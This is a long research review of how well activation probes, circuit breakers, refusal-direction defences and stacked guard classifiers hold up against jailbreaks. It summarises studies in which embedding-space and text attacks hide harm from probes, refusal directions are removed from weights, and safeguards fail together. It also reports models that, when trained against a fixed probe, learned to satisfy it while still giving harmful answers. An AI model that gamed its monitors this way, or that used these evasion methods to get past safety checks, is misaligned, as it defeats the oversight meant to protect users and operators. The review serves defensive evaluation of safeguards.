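The result closest to this report's question comes from Bailey and colleagues, who attacked a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, which scramble the activations that accompany harmful output. Their attack worked through the model's embeddings, aimed only to get an answer, and succeeded on 95% of harmful requests. They also fitted new detectors to this model, and many of these missed most or all of the successful attempts, even though the attack was not designed to evade them. On ordinary Llama, the detectors' recall generally stayed high against attacks that aimed only at an answer.

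Bailey and colleagues infer that circuit-breaker training may give a model an implicit harm detector. The model scrambles its activations when they resemble those of harmful text, so an attack can succeed only by avoiding that resemblance. If this inference is right, an attack that beats the circuit breaker may also evade external probes that detect the same resemblance, even if the attacker wasn't targeting the probes. The researchers found a similar pattern after latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely when its activations are disturbed.

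Some detectors still worked, which complicates this explanation. Probes on the reply caught the attacks, and the outlier detector on the prompt did much better than it had on ordinary Llama. Both should have failed if the attack had made everything about the request look harmless. The reply probes' success is especially hard to reconcile with the explanation, because circuit breakers train mainly on harmful replies, so an attack that evades them should hide harm most in the reply. The attack did hide some of the harm there, as the reply probes' scores fell much closer to the harmless range, but not far enough to get past the detection threshold.

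The outlier detector's success suggests another possible explanation. The researchers fitted their probes after circuit-breaker training, when plain harmful text already produced scrambled activations. A probe could then tell harmful text from harmless text by detecting the scrambling. A successful attack avoids scrambling, so the probe would miss it even if the model's original harm signal were still high. To check this, researchers could test the same attacks with a probe fitted before circuit-breaker training. If it flagged them, the newer probes had probably learned to detect the defence instead of the harm.

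On either explanation, a probe that reads the prompt adds less to a circuit-breaker model than its results on ordinary Llama would suggest. But there is no sign that the combination is easier to attack than ordinary Llama with the same probe. When Bailey and colleagues also targeted the detectors that had survived, they fooled those too, but the share of jailbreaks that still worked was somewhat lower, at above 75% with circuit breakers and above 60% with latent adversarial training, compared with about 90% on ordinary Llama. These are rough figures from one set of attacks.

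### From 9.6% to 100%

A few months earlier, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, had attacked the two models that Zou and colleagues released with their method. In the original evaluation, embedding-space attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral 7B and 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. Their improved attack raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also checked several replies to each request and counted a success if any was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

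The last step gave the attacker more chances per request, so the 100% is not strictly comparable with the original figures, but it is still a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker can do. Errors by the judge model don't seem to have inflated the figure much. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 replies by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, and the attacked model had given other replies to that same request that were harmful.

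The same attack also reached 100% success on three models without circuit breakers: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an earlier Mistral 7B. The result therefore doesn't establish that coupling made matters worse or that it was useless. Zou and colleagues started from different models, so there is no matched comparison. And when every model is at 100%, we can't tell from the success rate which was harder to break. The time or number of attempts each attack needed would be more informative.

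Estimated attack success rates against circuit-breaker versions of Llama 3 8B now range from 9.6% to 100%, with others at 41.7% (Yousefpour and colleagues) and 95%. Some of the spread comes from differences in training and scoring, but most of it probably reflects how good the attacks were. A low attack success rate is only an upper limit on how well a defence has done so far. The weakness doesn't depend on access to the embeddings, since Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against circuit breakers in 2025 with a text-based attack.

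### Retraining the probe after each attack

A defender can collect successful attacks and retrain the probe to catch them. Bailey and colleagues simulated this for more than 70 rounds. In each round, an attacker with the weights designed a new embedding-space attack against the current probe, and the defender then retrained the probe on that attack and all earlier ones. The retrained probe could always catch the earlier attacks, but even at the end the attacker could find a new one that fooled it.

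They tried this with two kinds of detector. One was a small neural network, and the jailbreak rate against it stayed high throughout. The other was a set of directions, with one added per round, that flagged a prompt if its activations lined up with any of them. The jailbreak rate against this one varied a lot and settled at an average of around 50%. The researchers suspect that the attacks sometimes failed for technical reasons and not because the defence was improving.

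Unsurprisingly, 70 directions were too few, since they leave more than 4,000 of each layer's dimensions unmonitored. But monitoring more dimensions is not enough on its own. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which also breaks and rebuilds a detector called JBShield, points out that the outlier detector used every dimension and still failed.

The experiment was limited to detectors that read the prompt, although detectors that read the reply had been harder to fool. The attacker might also eventually run out of new attacks, though Bailey and colleagues saw no clear sign of this after 70 rounds.

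They also tried the reverse, keeping the probe fixed and training the model to keep harm detectable by the probe under attack. An attack that took about ten minutes on ordinary Llama took about ten hours on the retrained model, and its success rate fell from 95% to 35%. The probe's recall was zero in both cases. Because one attack worked across many requests, the slowdown matters much less than it would if every request needed its own attack.

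### When training itself puts pressure on the probe

A model can also learn to evade a probe without an outside attacker. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores to train two models to be less harmful. One was a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals largely disabled, and the other was a Mistral 7B model with no built-in moderation. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to satisfy it completely but kept giving harmful answers, and their harmfulness scores stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

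Refitting the probe after every training step worked much better. Harmfulness fell substantially, and new linear probes still detected harm about as well as they had in the original models, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 compared with 0.88 and 0.89.

This result and Bailey and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding come from different situations. In the training experiment, the model changed in small steps, the probe was refitted after each one, and a penalty limited how far the model could drift from its original behaviour. Bailey and colleagues' attacker could design a whole new attack between refits. Refitting a probe may therefore work well during training without protecting the finished model from attackers.

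The trained models did better than the originals against two standard attacks, but the researchers warn that these were not targeted attacks and so cannot establish security. At the checkpoints chosen for testing, the models explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. In one example, the model treated a request for a bomb tutorial as a cooking question and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were garbled. The trained models' safety evidently depended much less on the refusal signal than ordinary Llama's did, since an attempt to remove refusal directions changed their harmfulness scores by at most 0.07 but raised Llama's from 0.09 to 0.76.

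### What hiding costs the attacker

An attack may get a harmful answer past a probe but make the answer worse. The harmfulness judge that Bailey and colleagues used could easily miss this, because it rates how harmful and helpful a reply looks and doesn't check whether the instructions would work. They therefore turned to writing database queries in SQL, a harmless task with answers they could check.

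Researchers fitted detectors to Gemma 2 2B that recognised when the model was writing SQL, and then attacked them through the model's embeddings. Almost all of the attacked replies still contained SQL, but the detectors missed nearly all of them. When the researchers ran the queries on a test database, however, fewer returned the right entries. The more layers at which an attack had to evade detection, the fewer correct queries the model wrote, with all four kinds of detector. The loss was slightly larger for detectors that used sparse autoencoders.

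This is the intermediate case described earlier, in which hiding makes an answer worse without preventing it. If the same is true of harmful requests, it would be a reason to read many layers at once. But the evidence comes from one small model and one task, and a better attack might reduce the loss in answer quality.

Bailey and colleagues found another limit when they tried to change a model's activations as much as possible without changing its behaviour. The activations could change a lot, but the model's output was mostly incoherent by the time their cosine similarity to their usual values had fallen to about 0.3, which is typical for activations from two unrelated harmless prompts.

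### What this means for hosted models

Most of these attacks require the model's weights, so they threaten circuit breakers in a downloadable model more directly than they threaten a probe on a hosted service. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding-space attacks unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models but useful as a sanity check.

There is still some reason to test hosted models this way. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare it to designing a building for loads several times greater than it should ever carry. They studied 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. Versions that revealed more of this knowledge under attacks on their embeddings or activations also tended to reveal more under text attacks.

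*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar relationship in 33 open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, including some with circuit breakers. The success rate of embedding-space attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87 with that of six text attacks combined. Plain harmful requests were even better at ranking the models, with a rank correlation of 0.94, although few succeeded.

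Both studies measured how readily models give harmful answers or reveal harmful knowledge, not whether text can hide harm from a probe. They support using attacks on the weights to find out which models are weaker. The operator of a hosted service can't use them to estimate how often users could get past its probe.

The text attacks by Bailey and colleagues are more relevant to that, but even their attacker could see the detector's exact score. They leave to future work whether attacks can succeed when the attacker learns only whether the system blocked a request, and whether an attack developed on a public model would work on a different one. Until someone settles these questions, operators have a good reason to keep probe scores private.

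### Newer and larger models

The 2024 experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) tested a probe on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, under conditions closer to those of a hosted service. The attacker was another language model, which received the result of each attempt and a brief explanation. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.91 on ordinary tests, but the attacker found inputs that the probe misclassified.

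This suggests that a larger model doesn't make a probe secure and that an attacker may not need the probe's exact scores. But the probe was meant to detect high-stakes conversations, not harmful ones. The attacker also had an easier task, since it only had to mislead the probe without also getting a harmful answer from the model.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its probe for Llama, which reads the start of the reply, caught every attack of two simpler kinds but only 65% of targeted attacks, which used a search to find wording with a low probe score. Of the targeted attacks, 30% succeeded. The probe's 65% recall is much better than the zero recall in the embedding experiments, but the search was modest, and a more determined attacker would probably do better. A similar probe for Mistral caught none of the targeted attacks.

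In the same study, the Llama probe appeared to succeed against a fourth kind of attack, stopping every attempt, but it also stopped every harmless reply in that test. It was reacting to the style of the opening text rather than to harm.

Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, reports that in models of up to nine billion parameters, a monitor on the prompt almost never flagged text attacks aimed only at compliance. The paper counted an attack as successful if the reply merely opened by agreeing. Attacks that also targeted a monitor trained on examples avoided detection, but almost never succeeded even by that standard. The samples were small, but the result, like that of the SQL experiment, suggests that evading some detectors makes an attack less effective.

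## Detectors that read the signal at several layers and positions

An attacker can evade a probe that reads one layer at one token by lowering a single number. Some newer detectors read many layers and tokens, on the theory that an input that looks harmless in one place will look wrong in another. Embedding-space attacks can still produce obfuscated activations that evade detectors combining several layers. But an attacker limited to text has much less control over activations, so the extra readings might help more against ordinary prompts.

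### A detector that needed two high scores

JBShield gives each prompt two scores. The first measures how far the prompt's activations lie along a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it is a version of the harm signal. The second uses a direction that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores pass their thresholds. It can therefore miss plain harmful requests, which matters little if the model refuses them itself. However, an attacker can evade detection by pushing just one of the scores below its threshold.

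JBShield's developers reported that targeted attacks on Llama 3 8B never succeeded. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar tested an attacker who could see the model's weights and every part of the detector but could change only the prompt's text. An attack succeeded if it got past the detector and drew an unsafe reply. The success rate averaged 46.2% across five versions of the main attack, or about 43% when including requests for which the search found no candidate prompt. Recalibrating JBShield on more or fewer examples didn't fix the problem.

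In these attacks, the harm score nearly always fell below its threshold, while the jailbreak score always stayed above its own. A rule that flagged a prompt when either score was above its threshold would have caught every attack. But the attacker had no reason to lower the jailbreak score, and nobody measured how many harmless prompts such a rule would flag.

Derya and Sunar also tried attacks with narrower aims, which help to show whether hiding harm is enough to get an answer.

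| What the attack tried to lower | Prompts with a harm score above the threshold | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal only | 93–98% | 1–6% |
| Jailbreak score only | 100% | 0% |
| Harm score only | 0% | 50% |
| Refusal signal and harm score | 0–1% | 41–53% |

Lowering the refusal signal alone left the harm score high, so tying refusal to the harm signal should help against that attack. Lowering the harm score alone produced a harmful answer half the time, and lowering the refusal signal as well added little. This suggests that Llama's refusals already depend a good deal on something close to the harm signal. However, altered text can confuse a model in other ways, and the experiment did not control for that. According to an appendix, the harm-only attack also failed to bring the score below its threshold. This contradicts the main results, so the experiment behind the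 50% figure needs to be repeated.

### Measuring how unusual a prompt looks

Derya and Sunar propose Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) as a replacement. It finds the refusal direction with the subtraction method of Arditi and colleagues, then measures the cosine similarity between that direction and the prompt's activations at the last five tokens in each of three layers. RTV then measures how far this profile of 15 similarities lies from the profiles of ordinary prompts.

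For this it uses Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each number usually varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. For two numbers, the distance is

d = √((z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²))

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which each value exceeds its average, and ρ is the correlation between the two values.

Suppose the similarities at two layers both average 0.2 among ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8. A prompt at (0.3, 0.3) is one standard deviation above average at both layers, and its Mahalanobis distance is √(0.4/0.36), or about 1.05. A prompt at (0.3, 0.1) is just as far from the average in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is √(3.6/0.36), or about 3.16, because the two similarities usually rise and fall together. Checking each layer separately would miss this prompt, since neither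 value is unusual.

RTV measures how far a prompt is from harmless prompts and from plain harmful ones, and keeps the smaller distance. It flags the prompt if that distance exceeds a threshold, which Derya and Sunar chose to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. So RTV detects prompts that resemble neither group, rather than harm itself, and relies on the model to refuse the plain harmful ones. A jailbreak with the profile of a plain harmful request would get past RTV, and it would succeed if something later in the model blocked the refusal, as the persona direction did in Zhong and Li's experiments.

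### What the extra readings added

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, against the attack that had beaten JBShield. It caught all 164 attack prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 81% of them at a 1% rate.

On standard jailbreaks, RTV at the 5% setting caught every prompt in five of nine categories but only 58% of the requests reworded by PAIR, while JBShield caught 77% of those. JBShield had an advantage because its developers give it examples of each kind of jailbreak in advance, and RTV needs none.

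Most of RTV's success against the earlier attack didn't require several layers.

| Layers read | Similarities in the profile | Attack prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 97.6% | 0.992 |
| 25 | 5 | 68.9% | 0.946 |
| 32 | 5 | 95.1% | 0.987 |
| 18 and 32 | 10 | 99.4% | 0.996 |
| 18, 25 and 32 | 15 | 100% | 0.995 |
| Five layers | 25 | 100% | 0.996 |

Reading more tokens helped somewhat more. RTV caught 92.7% when it read three layers but only the last token. Its advantage over JBShield on this attack seems to come mainly from flagging unusual profiles instead of requiring two high scores.

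Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their strongest attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests. It took about 13 times as much computation per request as the attack on JBShield, and nearly 100 times as much per success. They did not run the attack against a one-layer version of RTV, so it's unclear how much of the resistance came from reading several layers.

### Whether the attacker's two aims conflict

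Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's aims. The attacker has to push the activations away from the refusal direction to get an answer but, they argue, has to keep them aligned with it to look like a harmless prompt. However, models don't refuse harmless prompts, so lowering a harmful prompt's refusal signal should make it look more harmless.

A reversed sign may explain the confusion. The paper's formula subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one, so harmful prompts should be at the high end of the refusal direction. In its plots, however, harmful prompts have negative similarities and harmless prompts have mostly positive ones. If the plotted direction is reversed, the conflict disappears, because suppressing refusal moves a prompt towards the harmless group. The attacks on JBShield ended up between the two groups, as expected if the sign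 is reversed.

The outcomes also don't fit well with a conflict between looking normal to RTV and getting a harmful answer. Of 200 targeted attempts on RTV, 11 got past it, and all 11 also got a harmful answer. If looking normal made an answer harder to get, the model should have refused some of those 11 prompts.

An attacker may still find it hard to match fifteen correlated numbers at once, and an attack that moves a prompt only part of the way leaves it outside both groups. That would be a good reason to take many readings, but it differs from the reason Derya and Sunar give, and nobody has tested it separately.

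The 7% figure comes from attacks that RTV's designers built themselves. JBShield's developers tested their defence the same way and reported 0%. When a team fails to break its own defence, an outsider can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. RTV's team tuned its attack on 20 requests and limited the work spent on each attempt, and most attempts came close to that limit. It tested only Llama 3 8B and did not try embedding-space attacks. The result is encouraging, but 7% is best read as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

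### One layer against several

Liu, He and colleagues make the most direct comparison in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. Their detector, Sentinel, combines the last token's activations from five to eight layers in a small classifier. When they tested each layer separately, some disguises evaded detection at late layers but not early ones, while others evaded it mainly at the middle layers. They therefore chose layers that responded differently to different disguises.

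An attacker who knew everything about the detector fooled a one-layer version every time, after an average of 13 steps. Against a version that read several layers, the attacker's success rate started at 17% and never rose above 58%, even after hundreds of steps. Changes that lowered the harm score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones. This is fairly good evidence that extra layers make a detector harder to fool, but a detector that misses up to 58% of targeted attacks is still weak. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks are effectively infeasible.

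The success rates appear to count every prompt that fooled the detector, even if the model then gave no harmful answer, so fewer attacks may have been useful. Liu and colleagues don't give a false positive rate for this test. In a stricter version of the test, the attack also had to keep the activations close to those of a refused request. It consistently failed, but a real attacker would have no reason to accept that condition.

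### Following a prompt's neighbours through every layer

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose MTK, a detector that uses every layer. It stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it ranks these by their distance from a new prompt's activations and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. For example, if the three closest prompts are malicious and the fourth is benign, the nearest benign prompt has rank 4.

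Harmless prompts should have low ranks throughout, while jailbreaks tend to move between the two groups from layer to layer. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of ranks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on MTK and four older detectors, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. They estimated that attacks on the older detectors both evaded detection and got a harmful answer 60% of the time on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. For MTK, the rates were 17% and 13%, and its highest rate in any test was 19%.

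The researchers calculated these figures by multiplying the share of attacks that worked by the share the detector missed, rather than counting directly. This assumes the two are independent, unless the researchers measured misses only among attacks that worked. On Llama 2, 72% of attacks worked and MTK missed 24%, so the share that both worked and went undetected could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

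MTK's ranks also change in jumps, so an attacker can't calculate how a small change to the text would affect them. The attacks had to target a substitute for the ranks, which worked so poorly in 7 of 27 tests on Llama 2 that MTK caught every attack and almost none produced a harmful answer. An attacker who works by trial and error doesn't need that calculation, so the low success rates may partly reflect the choice of attack.

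There is some sign, however, that hiding from the detector makes attacks less effective. In the test where MTK missed the most attacks (71%), only 21% of attacks got a harmful answer.

### When a detector switches refusal on

In conditional steering, the system adds the refusal direction only when a detector triggers. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this in several kinds of language model, using a linear probe that scores the prompt once to determine whether to steer the whole reply. They didn't check every token because text written after a flagged prompt also scores as harmful, so the system would keep triggering itself and push replies towards refusal.

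Each layer adds its output to a running total. Refusal directions estimated from the output alone worked much better than directions estimated from the total. Steering with directions from the total, as in the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues, turned most replies to harmful prompts into repetitive text.

Results against targeted attacks varied by model. On Falcon-Mamba, which unlike most chat models is not a transformer, the probe flagged all 100 attacked prompts, and the defence reduced the attack success rate from 15.0% to 1.0%. On a transformer, designing the attack against the probe raised the success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%.

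The same kind of attack failed completely when the system added the refusal direction on every prompt, because there was no detector to fool. But with this constant steering, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 12% for both the probe-controlled version and the undefended model. In this case, making refusal depend on a harm probe keeps the model useful but also gives an attacker a target.

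The 12% figure is favourable to the probe, which was trained on the same kind of harmless prompt. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the probe wrongly flagged 21%. The steering added no protection, since sending a fixed refusal message whenever the probe fired worked just as well. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that an attacker who gets past the probe faces the undefended model.

### Reading the reply as well as the prompt

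Reading the reply gives a detector more positions to check, and HARC uses reply positions in training for a similar reason. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* argues that detectors need to read the reply. If a system lets through any activation that resembles a benign reference at one layer, it will miss attacks whose activations fall inside the benign region. Repeating the check at every token won't catch these attacks while their activations stay in that region.

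This is true almost by definition. It doesn't show that an attacker can find text that reaches the benign region, and it applies just as much to a probe that reads the reply at one layer. In November 2026, the paper's author reported errors in the evaluation code that leave all the experimental results unsupported. Those results include the ones for the Llama and Mistral probes in the previous section, so they shouldn't count as evidence about probes on replies.

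Better evidence comes from Bailey and colleagues' text attacks, where probes on the reply still caught some attempts. But readings from the prompt and the reply are probably not independent. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a flagged prompt makes later text score as harmful, which suggests that some of the signal carries over from the prompt to the reply. If so, an attack that hides harm in the prompt may also weaken the reading from the reply.

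### Refusal that re-forms after its direction is removed

Someone with the model's weights can leave out the detector, however many layers and positions it reads, and remove the refusal direction. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), removing this direction cut refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, aims to prevent this by removing the direction at random during training. Its success depends on how often training removes it.

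| How often training removed the direction | Attack success after removing the direction | Success of an automated text attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 77.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 10% of the time | 79.7% | 34.0% | 22.0% |
| Always | 0% | 0% | 49.5% |

Removing the direction occasionally gave some protection against the text attack but none against an attack that removes the direction. Removing it constantly stopped both attacks, but the model refused almost half of the harmless requests. The researchers recommend removing it half of the time as the best compromise.

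Other methods have also struggled against attackers who adapt. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews ART, which trains a model against simulated removal at whichever layer does the most damage. In its developers' tests, variants of the removal attack still succeeded 49% to 68% of the time. Another defence plants a decoy direction for the attacker to remove instead of the real one, but attack success returned to 65% when the attacker re-estimated the direction.

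Varying how refusals begin in the training data may be a simpler way to make refusal harder to remove. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that training on refusals that all start alike concentrates refusal in a few directions, and that varied openings can spread it out. The evidence comes from one model with about a billion parameters.

Russinovich instead assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal, and trains the model to give convincing but wrong answers afterwards. In seven of eight models, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests after refusal was removed contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. The protection is partial, because an attacker can compare many answers to the same question. Comparing 64 answers per question recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests tested on one model, and considerably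 more on some others. The method also doesn't protect against jailbreaks of the unaltered model, since the wrong answers are meant to appear only after someone removes refusal from the weights.

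## Measurements of whether layered safeguards fail together

A detector depends on the activations of one model, no matter how many layers it reads. Developers can also add other kinds of safeguards, such as guard classifiers, but these help less if they miss the same attacks as the detector.

Tests with standard attacks are encouraging. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested combinations drawn from 15 defences. The strongest combination it recommends uses six safeguards and cut attack success by an average of 97% on two older models. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut attack success by 100% and 96% respectively, but raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from zero to about 8%.

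Each extra safeguard of the same kind tended to reduce attack success by less. Two guard classifiers that judge replies cut attack success by 67% and 71% separately and by 84% together. If they had failed independently, the combined cut would have been roughly 90%. Adding two more guard classifiers increased the cut only to 88%. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models, and acknowledge that this may leave out attacks that target particular defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure with attacks designed for each safeguard.

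### Three meanings of failing together

Suppose a probe and a guard classifier protect a model, and an attacker wants an answer to one harmful request. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions:

- Can the attacker get the answer past each safeguard separately? One wording may get past the probe and a different wording past the guard classifier. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on this request.
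- Do both safeguards fail on the same input? They don't if the guard classifier blocks the wording that fooled the probe and the probe blocks the wording that fooled the guard classifier.
- What can an attacker achieve against the whole system? Someone who searches for a wording that beats both safeguards at once may find one that the separate attacks missed.

For a single request, separate attacks can get past each safeguard even though no prompt in a fixed set gets past all of them, and a new search can then find one that does. Testing with separate attacks can therefore suggest a shared weakness that no single prompt exploits, and testing with a fixed set of prompts can suggest protection that a new search would overcome. Success against the whole system matters most to an operator, but it doesn't show which safeguards contributed.

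The experiment included two probes on the same model, and the three measurements differed considerably in how much shared failure they showed. The correlation between the probes' failures was 0.65 when the attacker targeted each one separately and 0.94 on a shared set of prompts. Attacks against both probes together succeeded 75% of the time, slightly more often than the 73% against the better probe alone.

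### Seven safeguards and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and two open models, Vicuna 7B, which refuses fairly rarely, and Llama 2 7B, which refuses often. The main attacker was an automated search for fluent prompts. It had access to the model's output scores and to whether the safeguard blocked a prompt, and it attacked each safeguard three times. A second attacker, a language model with access to the replies, made about a thirtieth as many attempts.

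The table gives the results for Vicuna. The last column covers 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | How it works | Success of main attack | Success of second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with statistically unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
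| Early-layer probe | Reads activations from an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations from a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | Judges the text with a separate model of eight billion parameters | 3% | 19% | 26% |

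An AI grader judged each reply five times, and the majority verdict counted. One of the researchers also labelled 618 replies, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with the grader's 402. Using the human labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to six percentage points but didn't change the conclusions about joint failure.

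### Two runs of one attack already agree

When the main attacker targeted each safeguard separately, the correlations between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 in the fifteen pairs that don't include the guard classifier. Correlations this high could come from shared weaknesses, but they could also arise because some requests would succeed even without any safeguards.

As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack on unprotected Vicuna three times and found an average correlation of 0.620 between runs. At a success rate of 74%, two runs would then both succeed on about 67 of the 100 requests, compared with 55 if their successes were independent. None of the fifteen pairs was clearly above the control. Five exceeded 0.620, but by no more than 0.026, and the control's own correlations ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

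The safeguards' failures are correlated mostly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Once the researchers accounted for how often each request succeeded on the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. Difficulty explained 83% of the association under a second method. Littlewood and Strigini had described the same effect in intrusion detectors.

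Two safeguards can fail on the same requests because they share a design or because attacks succeed more easily on those requests. Correlated failures therefore don't by themselves show that the safeguards detect harm in the same way. The safeguards still aren't independent, since the same attacks get through whatever the cause.

A more basic limitation is that five of the six safeguards in these pairs left attack success within the margin of error of the unprotected model's. Comparing two safeguards that have almost no effect is much like comparing two attacks on the unprotected model, so their correlation should be close to the control. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether two effective safeguards would fail together.

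Correlations with the guard classifier were much lower, at 0.01 to 0.11, but these can mislead too. The highest was with the likelihood filter. Attacks got past the guard classifier on 3% of requests and past the filter on 72%, and with rates that far apart, 0.11 is about as high as the correlation could go. So despite the low correlation, nearly every request that succeeded against the guard classifier also succeeded against the filter.

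An earlier version of *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75, the range that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites. That range is poor evidence that different safeguards share weaknesses, because the searches for attacks shared random choices. Two safeguards that blocked nothing could therefore face exactly the same attack and appear to fail together. The revised experiment randomises each search separately and adds the control.

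### Safeguards that change nothing

The researchers tested whether safeguards failed on the same input. They collected the 800 final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against unprotected Vicuna, and tested every prompt on every safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so their failures had a correlation of 1. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model, because neither had any effect. Without the unprotected model in the comparison, they would have looked like two safeguards with the same weaknesses. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard classifier 786.

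A safeguard can block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, and the results still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but added more protection, because many of those would have succeeded.

### An accurate probe that stopped no attacks

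The middle-layer probe is the safeguard closest to the harm signal discussed in earlier sections. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests. When the main attacker targeted it on Vicuna, it blocked none of the 300 resulting prompts, all of which scored well below its threshold.

Having to avoid the probe barely lowered the attack's success rate, which was 73% with the probe and 74% without it. This is fairly strong evidence that, for a weakly protected model, an attacker can use ordinary text to hide harm from a probe and still get an answer. The result contrasts with Mosafer's finding that attacks designed to avoid a trained monitor almost never succeeded.

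On Llama 2, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, all from cases where the search had found no prompt that evaded the probe. The attack on the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests, so the probe prevented few answers that the attacker would otherwise have obtained, though it may have made some searches harder.

The probe was also less precise than its AUROC suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, but at that threshold the probe flagged 26% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless text (AUROC 0.87) better than it separated harmful from harmless requests (0.64), so it mainly detected topic or style.

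### What the whole system let through

The main attack succeeded on 3.0% of requests against the guard classifier alone and on 2.3% with all seven safeguards in place, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the other six safeguards raised refusals of the harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

The effect of stacking is easier to see without the guard classifier. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests against the other six safeguards together and on 65% against the best of the six alone, so combining them helped somewhat. Estimating the combined rate by counting only the requests on which the attacker had beaten every safeguard separately gave 47%, ten percentage points too low. The same method underestimated attack success by seven to nine points for four pairs of safeguards tested in the same way, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

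Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the underestimates to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the search could explain much of the gap. Two attacks on unprotected Vicuna each succeed on about 74 requests, but both succeed on only 67, so the same method would estimate a seven-point reduction even with no safeguards in place. The method is therefore biased even when safeguards don't interact.

The full system refused 83 of the harmless requests, while separate tests predicted 60. Chance can't explain the difference, because nobody searched over those requests. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator change how the model replies, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes then read activations from a model already operating with those changes. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the full system refused 398.

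Interactions between safeguards can also disable one completely. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers combined four defences for an agent's memory, and one defence lost access to the stored data and failed on every question. It crashed visibly, so they could fix it before the reported tests. They warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

### The guard classifier under a second attack

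The attack success rate against the guard classifier rose from 3% to 19% with the second attacker, even though that attacker made far fewer attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the second attacker's prompts looked more benign to the classifier. They add that the classifier was still useful, because 81% of attempts failed.

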